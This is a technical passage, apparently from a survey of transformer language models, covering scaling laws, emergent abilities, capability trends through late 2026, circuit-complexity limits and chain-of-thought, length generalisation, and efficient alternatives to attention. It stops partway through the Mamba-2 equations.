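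Part of the disagreement came from how the two teams counted parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out embedding tables, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted all parameters. This matters in small models. Six blocks of the size used in the 2017 encoder hold about 19 million parameters, and an embedding table for 50,000 tokens holds 26 million. Doubling the vector length quadruples the parameters in the blocks but only doubles those in the table, so the full count grows less than threefold. A study of small models that ignores the table therefore makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does. Gundlach and colleagues mention two further causes, the small scale of the 2020 experiments and a warm-up period (the start of training, when the learning rate rises) that was the same length in every run.

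*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that reconstructed part of the data, found that the published confidence intervals for the correction's fitted formula were implausibly narrow for a study of about 400 models. But the rule of equal growth doesn't depend on that formula alone, since the other two methods also produced it.

The Chinchilla rule also minimises only the cost of training. A company that will run a model billions of times saves money by training a smaller network on more text than the rule prescribes. According to Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), leading models now go up to 100 times past the Chinchilla optimum for this reason.

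### Lower loss and new abilities

A scaling law predicts the average loss over all tokens, and few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic or legal reasoning. The same small fall in loss could therefore come from slightly better predictions everywhere or from a new skill that matters in one sentence out of a thousand.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their many examples, a mix of short arithmetic problems, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy climbed steeply once the model had 13 billion parameters. In another, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, but Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance.

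Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others, and that p rises smoothly as models grow. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer of k tokens then records an accuracy of pᵏ:

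| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct, 5 tokens | Whole answer correct, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

The first column rises steadily, while the last stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens of each answer needed changing, the jump became a gradual improvement. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance, at rates too low for the original tests to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give either full credit or none. The team also produced sudden "abilities" in image networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

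This reply explains much of Wei and colleagues' evidence, and they had already noticed that the probability of the right answer often improved while accuracy stayed flat. But strict scores often match what people need. An accountant has no use for a sum with four correct digits out of five, so a model whose accuracy rises from 3% to 59% has become useful in a way that the smooth score doesn't show.

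Some changes are sudden even when measured with a smooth score. Olsson and colleagues saw in-context learning rise abruptly as induction heads formed, and the rise appeared in the loss itself, which has no all-or-nothing step. They saw this while individual models were training, however, not by comparing models of different sizes.

Smooth scores make it easier to forecast an ability, but only if someone has thought to test for it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

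### The trend to late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The last score comes from Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, of 11 November 2026. The best score rose by about 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Models without such reasoning gained about 6 points a year. At 14 points a year from the first reasoning model, the best score would have reached about 167 by November 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored well above that. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models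 improve 52%*, cites a newer Epoch estimate of 16.6 points a year. The points have no everyday meaning, and equal increases in score may not be equal gains in ability.

METR, which tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. The newsletter Understanding AI puts this at about two seconds for GPT-2 and about three hours for GPT-5, a 5,400-fold increase in six and a half years, or a doubling roughly every six months. In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, the example discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

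The rate of this growth is more certain than any single time horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%.

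Equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The full title of METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

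### Progress without lower loss

Much of the rise in capabilities since 2024 comes from training done after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics exercises or programs with tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This teaches the model to use long chains of intermediate steps. When answering a hard question, it can then use more compute by writing more steps.

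Pretraining loss hardly reflects any of this. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model from the same company. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on Epoch's index. (Epoch's own table has 129 and 147, a gap of 18 points instead of 22.) Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss measures how well the pretrained model compresses text and doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

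OpenAI's history shows the same pattern over a longer period. Its pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the index rose from 126 to 153. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining, but it also relays a doubt about the loss figures. With GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a vocabulary with longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so the figures could hide some improvement if the company didn't adjust for the change.

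The effects of reinforcement learning and reasoning at run time are hard to separate because, as Epoch AI notes, heavier use of both began within a few months of each other. One hint about what the gains depended on is that progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions.

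nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that each company sped up once, but at different times. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Some people attribute the second change to AI agents helping with research. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later. The scores are too sparse and noisy to rule out either explanation.

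To estimate how much models improve when pretraining quality stays the same, Ivanov took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's index score from its release date and the loss of its underlying pretrained model. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. Roughly half of the progress therefore came from something other than better text prediction, although the plausible range is 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models.

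### The loss began to fall faster

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques only make use of an intelligence that comes from training a network to predict a very large body of data. If so, loss is the best single measure of progress. OpenAI computes it on a fixed set of its own code that the models have not trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Because loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct token, these values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about one half.

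Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to METR's plot of 13 of these models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then 7.1 times faster, by 0.156 a year. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of 4 to 10 times.

Under the power law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's drop should be smaller than the last. If the drops get larger instead, compute grew faster than before, researchers found better methods or data, or the measurements are misleading.

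The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity at once. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up and should flatten. Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, partly fits this explanation. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, perhaps because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

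The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a different worry, that newer models train on more code and the test consists of code. Ivanov's results with open models ease this worry somewhat, since using web text instead of code hardly changed them. OpenAI also admits that its test set is small.

Neither Epoch's index nor METR's own index shows a matching break in early 2026. In a METR research note of 5 December 2026, three researchers hypothesize that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many tokens of output to work through a problem. Both abilities raise scores on benchmarks that allow long answers. Under this hypothesis, OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from the second ability until 2025 and more from the first in 2026, which would bend the loss curve but not the index.

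### Dividing the credit

Researchers have measured several sources of progress, but in different units and at different scales, so nobody can add up the estimates:

| Source of progress | Estimate | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | Training budgets grew 4.1 times a year | Notable models |
| Better training text | 12 times less compute for the same score | Small models, 2019–2025 |
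| Better model designs and training methods | 3.7 times less compute | The same experiment |
| Transformer instead of LSTM | 352 times less compute | Extrapolated to 2023 budgets |
| Chinchilla rule instead of Kaplan's | 3.7 times less compute | Calculated for 2023 budgets |
| Everything that doesn't lower the pretraining loss | About half the yearly rise in Epoch's index | 19 open models, 2025–2026 |

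The first, fourth and fifth rows come from Gundlach and colleagues. Their figure for the Chinchilla rule assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's exponents until then, which they can't confirm.

For the second and third rows, Patel and Han trained small models with each combination of year and ingredient, such as a 2019 design on 2025 text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The public text of 2019 was about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, much like GPT-2's training data. By 2025 researchers could use scrapes of the whole web, filtered by networks trained to recognise useful pages. The gains from text and from design were mostly independent, so better text would probably have helped other architectures too. Patel and Han caution that filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from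 poor text as well.

They also argue that better designs were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, not because they saved compute. Large runs tend to fail because the correction signal explodes or vanishes, memory runs out, or the work becomes too slow, and much architecture research has gone into removing these obstacles. The argument applies even more strongly to the original transformer. GPT-3 took about 100,000 times as much compute to train as the base translation model of 2017, far more than a step-by-step LSTM could practically have used.

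The regular fall in loss, by contrast, also occurs in recurrent networks that train in parallel and in convolutional networks for images. These networks follow power laws too, with exponents or final scores close to the transformer's. The transformer deserves credit because researchers first reached large scales with it, and because its lead over the ordinary LSTM grew along the way.

Developers then added reinforcement learning, run-time reasoning and tools to pretrained models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge, later training as giving it access to that knowledge, and the harness (the software that lets a model run programs and work through a task) as letting it apply the knowledge. In principle, none of these later stages requires self-attention, because each needs only a network that generates text. But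 they benefit from a good pretrained model, and so indirectly from whatever made large-scale pretraining possible. Epoch's index can't show how much they would add to a recurrent model with the same loss, because almost all the models on it are transformers.

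## What can a transformer not compute?

Reasoning models gained much of their lead by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Mathematical work on transformers suggests one reason this helps. A transformer that must answer at once can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however long its input is, but each token it writes adds another pass through the network. Most of this work is about what a transformer could compute with perfectly chosen parameters, which training may never find.

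### Two proofs of great power

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved that a transformer with trainable positional encodings can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences to any accuracy. A function is continuous if small changes in its input never make its output jump. The theorem also requires a fixed sequence length and bounded inputs, and it measures the average error over the input range. The blocks can be tiny, with two heads and a feed-forward layer four numbers wide, as long as there are enough of them.

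The proof divides the range of inputs into small cells and treats all inputs in a cell as the same. Attention layers then give each token a number that depends on the whole sequence, so that "I" gets different numbers in "I am happy" and "I am Bob". Finally, feed-forward layers look up the right output for each number. The network is therefore a huge lookup table. For n tokens of d numbers each and cells of width δ, it needs on the order of

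n × (1/δ)^(dn)

blocks. With ten tokens of one number each, rounded to tenths, that is about 100 billion blocks. Yun and colleagues showed that an arbitrary continuous function really can require that many parameters. The theorem therefore gives no information about what a network of 12 or 100 blocks can do.

In *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved that for every Turing machine, there is a transformer with one encoder layer and three decoder layers that simulates it. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules. Given enough time and tape, it can run any program.

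The decoder generates one vector for each step of the Turing machine, containing the machine's state and the symbol it is reading. To produce the next vector, a feed-forward network looks up the rule that applies. An attention layer then uses the machine's past moves to work out which tape cell it is now on. Another attention layer finds the machine's last visit to that cell and copies the symbol it wrote there, so the generated sequence serves as the tape. A machine with 10 states and 3 symbols needs vectors of only 43 numbers.

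The proof of Turing completeness assumes that a transformer can generate as many vectors as it needs and that each head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score. It also assumes unlimited precision, mainly for the positional encodings. At fixed precision there are only finitely many position vectors, so in a long enough sequence many positions share the same vector, and the transformer is no longer Turing complete.

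Both proofs set the parameters by hand. As Pérez and colleagues point out, being Turing complete doesn't ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice. Researchers proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks are also Turing complete, so this property can't explain why transformers displaced them.

### A fixed number of parallel steps

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) compares transformers that have limited precision and answer after a single pass with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which turns some input bits into one output bit. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is also the number of steps that must happen one after another. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, for some fixed k.

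Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a limited-precision transformer can solve only problems in the class TC0. These are the problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth is the same for every input length n and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A transformer has the same number of blocks whether it receives 10 tokens or 10,000. Each block adds, multiplies, exponentiates and compares numbers, and threshold circuits of fixed depth can do all of that, even when adding thousands of numbers at once.

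Merrill and Sabharwal allowed each number about log n bits for an input of n tokens. For a million tokens that is 20 bits, enough to record a position. More precise arithmetic wouldn't remove the limit, because Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, extended the result to numbers whose length in bits grows as any fixed power of n.

Many useful problems are in TC0. Those outside it are mostly outside only if an unproved conjecture holds:

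| Problem | In TC0? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Adding many numbers, multiplying or dividing two | Yes | Proved |
| Checking that the brackets in a formula match | Yes | Proved |
| Parity: is the number of ones in a string odd? | Yes | Proved |
| Tracking a sequence of swaps of four objects | Yes | Proved |
| Tracking a sequence of swaps of five objects | No | If TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Working out whether (0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1) is true, for formulas of any length | No | If TC0 ≠ NC1 |
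| Finding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula | No | If TC0 ≠ NP |
| Computing the permanent of a table of numbers | No | Proved |

NC1 is the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of the products of every possible choice of one entry from each row and column. The table's entry for the permanent relies on a 1999 proof about TC0 circuits that follow a simple common pattern across input lengths, and Chiang showed that transformers fall within this version of TC0.

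According to *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), TC0 is widely believed to differ from NC1, but this is unproved. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) reports that, for circuits without the common pattern, nobody has proved that any explicit problem needs more gates than TC0 allows. Such conjectures can fail. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that many other hardness results had relied on it. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the company's theoretical results up to 7 October, lists none that settles whether TC0 equals NC1.

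### Five objects and many swaps

Suppose five people each hold a ball of a different colour, and pairs of them keep swapping. Anna starts with red, Ben with blue and Clara with green. If Anna and Ben swap first, and then Ben and Clara, Clara ends up with red. If Ben and Clara swap first, and then Anna and Ben, Ben ends up with red. The final arrangement depends on the order of the swaps, so counting how often each pair swapped isn't enough to work it out.

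A recurrent network can track the order of five objects through a series of swaps with a small memory, because there are only 120 possible arrangements and each swap turns one into another. It needs one step per swap. A parallel machine can be faster by repeatedly combining neighbouring steps in pairs, as ParaRNN does, since two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement. A million swaps then take about 20 rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but a transformer has a fixed number of blocks, so a long enough series needs more rounds of this method than the transformer has blocks.

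David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five objects as they are rearranged is as hard as any problem in NC1. If a fixed number of rounds were enough for sequences of every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. A fixed number of rounds is enough for four objects because their possible rearrangements have a simpler structure.

Merrill and Sabharwal stress that such limits apply only to long enough inputs. If one block could do one round of pairing, 12 blocks would be enough for 4,096 swaps.

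### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is in TC0 because threshold gates can count. For a string of four bits, one layer of four gates tests whether the string has at least 1, 2, 3 or 4 ones, with one gate for each threshold. Adding the results with alternating signs gives 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Three ones give 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, and two ones give 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0.

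Pérez and colleagues proved that a transformer without positional encodings can't recognise parity, which is whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. Attention computes averages, so the strings 01 and 0011 produce the same output because they have the same proportion of ones, even though the first has one and the second has two. With information about length, a transformer can turn the average back into a count.

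Training still has trouble finding this solution, for two reasons. First, knowing 19 bits of a random 20-bit string doesn't help predict whether the total is odd. A network that handles only 19 bits correctly is therefore right half the time, the same as guessing, so training gets almost no signal that it is close. Second, the answer flips each time the count rises by one. A network trained on 10-bit strings has to reproduce 10 flips, but those examples don't determine what it should do at a count of 11, so it can fit all of them and still fail on longer strings.

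### What intermediate steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal's limit doesn't cover a decoder that builds on its own earlier output, running all its blocks again for each new token. In the swap example, it can write down who holds which ball after every swap. Each new line then depends only on the previous line and the next swap, which is an easy lookup. Parity becomes just as easy if the model writes "odd" or "even" after every bit.

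In 2024 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how a decoder's power grows with the number of tokens it writes. If it writes t tokens after an input of length n, it can do anything that a Turing machine can do in t steps. In the other direction, a Turing machine can reproduce whatever the decoder does in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The squares arise because each new token can attend to all the earlier ones. The theorem has these consequences:

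| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the decoder can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more |
| About n | Also everything that a fixed memory can solve in one reading, including five-object tracking |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof adapts the construction of Pérez and colleagues to decoder-only models. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that it also changes the mask and normalisation slightly. The earlier Turing completeness result doesn't conflict with the TC0 limit, because it too relies on generating one vector for each step of the machine.

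Writing out intermediate steps gives up some of the parallelism that made the transformer successful. A model that writes 1,000 tokens makes 1,000 passes one after another, much as an LSTM does. Training on existing solutions can still be parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) suggested that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will face similar limits in a single pass. They call this the parallelism tradeoff.

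### Inputs longer than those in training

Researchers have long observed that transformers struggle with inputs longer than any they trained on. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, tested this on a task in which five people randomly swap five coloured balls. They trained small models on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps and gave them only the final arrangement as the right answer.

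They compared ordinary transformers with recurrent transformers, which apply the same blocks repeatedly. In training, the recurrent models applied their blocks once per swap, so the amount of sequential computation grew with the problem. The table gives the share of test sequences for which a model got all five balls right, averaged over three training runs. All four models used one token per swap and no positional encoding, so information about the order came only from the mask.

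| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth, 7 blocks | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Fixed depth, 12 blocks with longer vectors | 38.1% | 0.0% |
| Recurrent, 1 repeated block | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Recurrent, 4 repeated blocks with longer vectors | 99.4% | 35.1% |

The fixed-depth model, with 7 blocks, used about as much compute as the smallest recurrent model, and both were perfect on new sequences of 2 to 10 swaps. On 20 to 40 swaps, the fixed-depth model placed 20.2% of individual balls correctly, no better than guessing among five. Repeating the same blocks clearly helped, but every model scored close to zero on 40 to 80 swaps.

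The form of the input mattered as much as the architecture. When Jung and colleagues added sine-and-cosine position encodings to the smallest recurrent model, its accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps fell from 90.6% to 18.0%, probably because the encodings tied what it had learned to positions seen in training. When they also spelled out each swap as a short sentence, accuracy fell to 0.3%, although the model still solved every test sequence of the training length. Extra repetitions at test time helped up to a point: in one run of a medium-sized model, 25% more repetitions raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, while three times as many gave 24.4%.

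The TC0 limit probably doesn't explain these failures. Combining 40 swaps in pairs takes only 6 rounds, so 12 blocks should be deep enough. The recurrent models also failed on the longest sequences, where they had at least 40 repetitions. The networks lacked a rule that works at every length, and training on short sequences did little to favour one. Merrill and Sabharwal had suggested using such experiments to test the conjecture itself, since perfect generalisation on five-object tracking would suggest that the problem is in TC0, but failure doesn't suggest that it is outside TC0.

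### How far the limits bind in practice

These theorems don't explain some well-known weaknesses of language models. In 2022 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic, such as adding many numbers or multiplying large ones. Both tasks are in TC0, so a transformer's depth didn't rule them out. GPT-3's trouble with four-digit sums was also a failure of learning. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow admits he failed to imagine that AI would be finding proofs by itself within five years.

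Those proofs include one about the permanent of a table of numbers, which no transformer can compute in a single pass. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written, computer-checked proofs about the permanent. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they establish that circuits built from additions and multiplications need more gates to compute it than any fixed power of the table's size. A model can write such a proof despite its single-pass limit because proving a theorem about the permanent is a different task from computing it, and the model can spend many tokens on the proof.

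Writing out intermediate steps removes the depth limit in principle, but the steps have to be reliable. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, independently, completes 1,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Tools avoid much of this problem. A model can write a few lines of code to track the swaps, and a computer will process a million of them almost instantly and without mistakes. The model only has to recognise that the task calls for a program and write it correctly.

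The limits matter most when a model can't write out intermediate steps or use tools. Image classifiers make a single pass, as do recommendation models that must answer within milliseconds, but their tasks may not need long chains of dependent operations. If the conjecture is true, a language model does face the limit when asked to name the holder of the red ball after thousands of swaps without writing out the steps. Writing them out solves this problem, but every extra token increases the computation attention requires.

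## Has anything replaced self-attention?

None of the leading open models has dropped self-attention completely. By September 2026, however, most new open designs used full attention in only some of their layers, or in none, and used operations that require less compute in the rest. The main reason is that long documents and multi-step AI agent tasks can fill a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and full attention requires a lot of compute at that length.

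### Two costs that grow with length

While a model takes in a prompt of n tokens, each head compares n queries with n keys. While it writes an answer, each head compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, which the model keeps in its key-value cache. According to Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey from Alibaba, the cache for one text takes up

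2 × T × L × H × d × s bytes

where T is the number of tokens, L the number of layers, H the number of heads that store keys and values, d the length of each key or value, and s the number of bytes per number. The 2 stands for one key and one value. The table works this out for a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer, keys and values of 128 numbers, and 2 bytes per number.

| Cost | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | Increase |
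|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per head and layer, to take in the text | 100 million | 10 billion | 100 times |
| Comparisons per head and layer, for each new token | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 times |
| Key-value cache | 5.2 GB | 52 GB | 10 times |

The mask hides about half of the comparisons in the first row, but this doesn't change how their number grows with the length of the text. The comparisons also make up most of the arithmetic for long texts. In the transformer block that Droppo and Elibol's formulas describe, the share of multiplications that depends on the length of the text is only 3% at 100 tokens, but about three quarters at 10,000 tokens and 97% at 100,000.

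Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2026) point out in *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* that memory is usually the tighter limit when a model generates text. Each simultaneous request needs its own cache, so one machine can serve fewer people when conversations are longer.

### Weaker recall in long contexts

A model that accepts a million tokens may still use them badly. *CorpusQA* (2026) tests models on questions that require analysing a whole collection of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 80.19 with 128,000 tokens to 50.73 with a million, though it was still far ahead of the other models tested at that length. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that 26 models lost a median of 10.4 percentage points of accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Much of the loss came from models inventing answers about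 things the documents never mentioned. Llama 3.3 70B did this 42% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 54% at 128,000.

The decline varies widely between models. In *ATLAS* (2026), most of the 26 models declined steadily up to 128,000 tokens, and some then dropped suddenly. Reasoning models scored higher on average at every length. *AgentLongBench* (2026) found that Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 points up to 2 million tokens, while GPT-4.1 fell below 30 at 1 million.

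Finding one stated fact in a long text is also easier than using the text in other ways. *LEAPS* (2026) compared 30 models on texts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Some models with similar recall scores differed in their ability to learn a pattern or track something that changed, and both abilities weakened as texts grew. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that leading models did well on several simple versions of its tasks and much worse on harder ones.

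These tests compare whole systems, so they can't show how much of the decline comes from attention. The softmax could contribute, though, because every added token takes some of the weight. Suppose the relevant token scores 8 higher than every other token. It gets 75% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, 23% among 10,000 and 3% among 100,000. A trained head can avoid this by producing larger score differences, but they have to grow as the text gets longer.

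### Sharing and compressing keys and values

The mildest remedy is to store less for each token. In multi-query attention, all the query heads in a layer share one key and one value per token. In grouped-query attention, each group of heads shares its own key and value. If the 32 heads in the example share 8 sets of keys and values, the cache at 100,000 tokens shrinks from 52 GB to 13 GB, or to 1.6 GB if they share one set.

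Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one short vector per token. The layer merges the conversion from this vector to every head's keys and values into the weight matrices that process queries and outputs, so it doesn't have to compute the keys and values themselves. Rotary position encoding would prevent this merging because it rotates the full-length keys, so DeepSeek stores a small positional part separately.

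These methods keep every token available for lookup. They shrink the cache by a constant factor, so it still grows in proportion to the text, and they don't change the number of comparisons.

### Consulting fewer tokens

Sparse attention compares each query with only some of the keys. The simplest version is a sliding window. If each token attends only to the latest 4,096 tokens, a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 24 times fewer comparisons. A fact from further back can reach the current token only if earlier tokens have passed it along through the layers.

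Newer versions of sparse attention select tokens by content. Qwen Sparse Attention, from Alibaba, summarises small blocks of tokens and uses the summaries to choose the blocks that fit the query. It then applies ordinary softmax attention to the original tokens in those blocks. If the selection misses a relevant block, the softmax can't attend to its tokens.

Batista and colleagues, at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, showed that each step may need only a small part of the cache. They restricted the remaining full-attention layers of six trained models without changing any parameters. Each restricted layer read a window of recent tokens, the first 256 tokens of the text, and a limited number of 32-token pages whose keys best matched the query. A search procedure chose the window size and the number of pages for each layer. For every model, at least one setting kept average accuracy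 on 21 long-context datasets within half a percentage point of the original. With 256,000 tokens of context, three of the models, with 4 billion to 397 billion parameters, generated text 2.1 to 2.2 times as fast.

The accuracy tests went only up to 64,000 tokens, so they don't show whether the method stays accurate at the longer lengths where its speedups are largest. The method also keeps the whole cache in memory, because any page might be needed later, and slows the models down on short texts.

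### Dropping the softmax

A fixed-size memory requires a larger change, because the softmax needs all of a query's scores before a model can average the values. In 2020 Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential in the softmax with a plain dot product φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a fixed function that makes every number positive. The output for token i is then

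yᵢ = Σⱼ [φ(qᵢ) · φ(kⱼ)] vⱼ / Σⱼ [φ(qᵢ) · φ(kⱼ)]

where j runs over all tokens up to i. The factor φ(qᵢ) occurs in every term, so it can move outside both sums:

yᵢ = φ(qᵢ)ᵀSᵢ / φ(qᵢ)ᵀzᵢ

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ  and  zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)

S is a table with one row for each number in a key and one column for each number in a value, and z is a vector as long as a key. Neither depends on the query, and both stay the same size as the text grows, so the layer is a recurrent network that updates S and z with each token. A chip can still compute all the sums in parallel during training.

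The earlier example of "the river bank" shows what happens to the information. The example's keys and queries contain no negative numbers, so φ can leave them unchanged.

| After the token | Added to the memory | S (first row; second row) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | Key (0, 1), value (1, 0) | (0, 0); (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| river | Key (2, 0), value (0, 1) | (0, 2); (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| bank | Key (1, 1), value (1, 1) | (1, 3); (2, 1) | (3, 2) |

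The query of "bank", (2, 0), reads (2, 6) from S and 6 from z. Dividing the first by the second gives an output of (0.33, 1.00), which is close to the (0.23, 0.95) from softmax attention. But the first row of S now holds the sum of what "river" and "bank" added to it, and no later query can separate the two.

In a head whose keys and values have 128 numbers each, S always holds 16,384 numbers, while the key-value cache holds 25.6 million after 100,000 tokens. Katharopoulos and colleagues found that their network generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster than an ordinary transformer, with similar quality on image generation and speech recognition. This method cannot reproduce the softmax exactly, because φ would have to produce infinitely long vectors.

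### State space models and controlled forgetting

State space models derive almost the same formula from the mathematics of systems that change over time. The early ones updated their memory in the same way at every token, which made them equivalent to a convolution over the whole past. Mamba, from 2023, uses each token to compute how much to write to memory and how much existing memory to keep. This suits language better, but the original Mamba made poor use of GPUs' fast matrix multiplication.

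Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, redesigned it as Mamba-2 to fix this. Each head keeps a table H of fixed size:

Hₜ = aₜHₜ₋₁ + bₜuₜᵀ  and  rₜ = Hₜᵀcₜ

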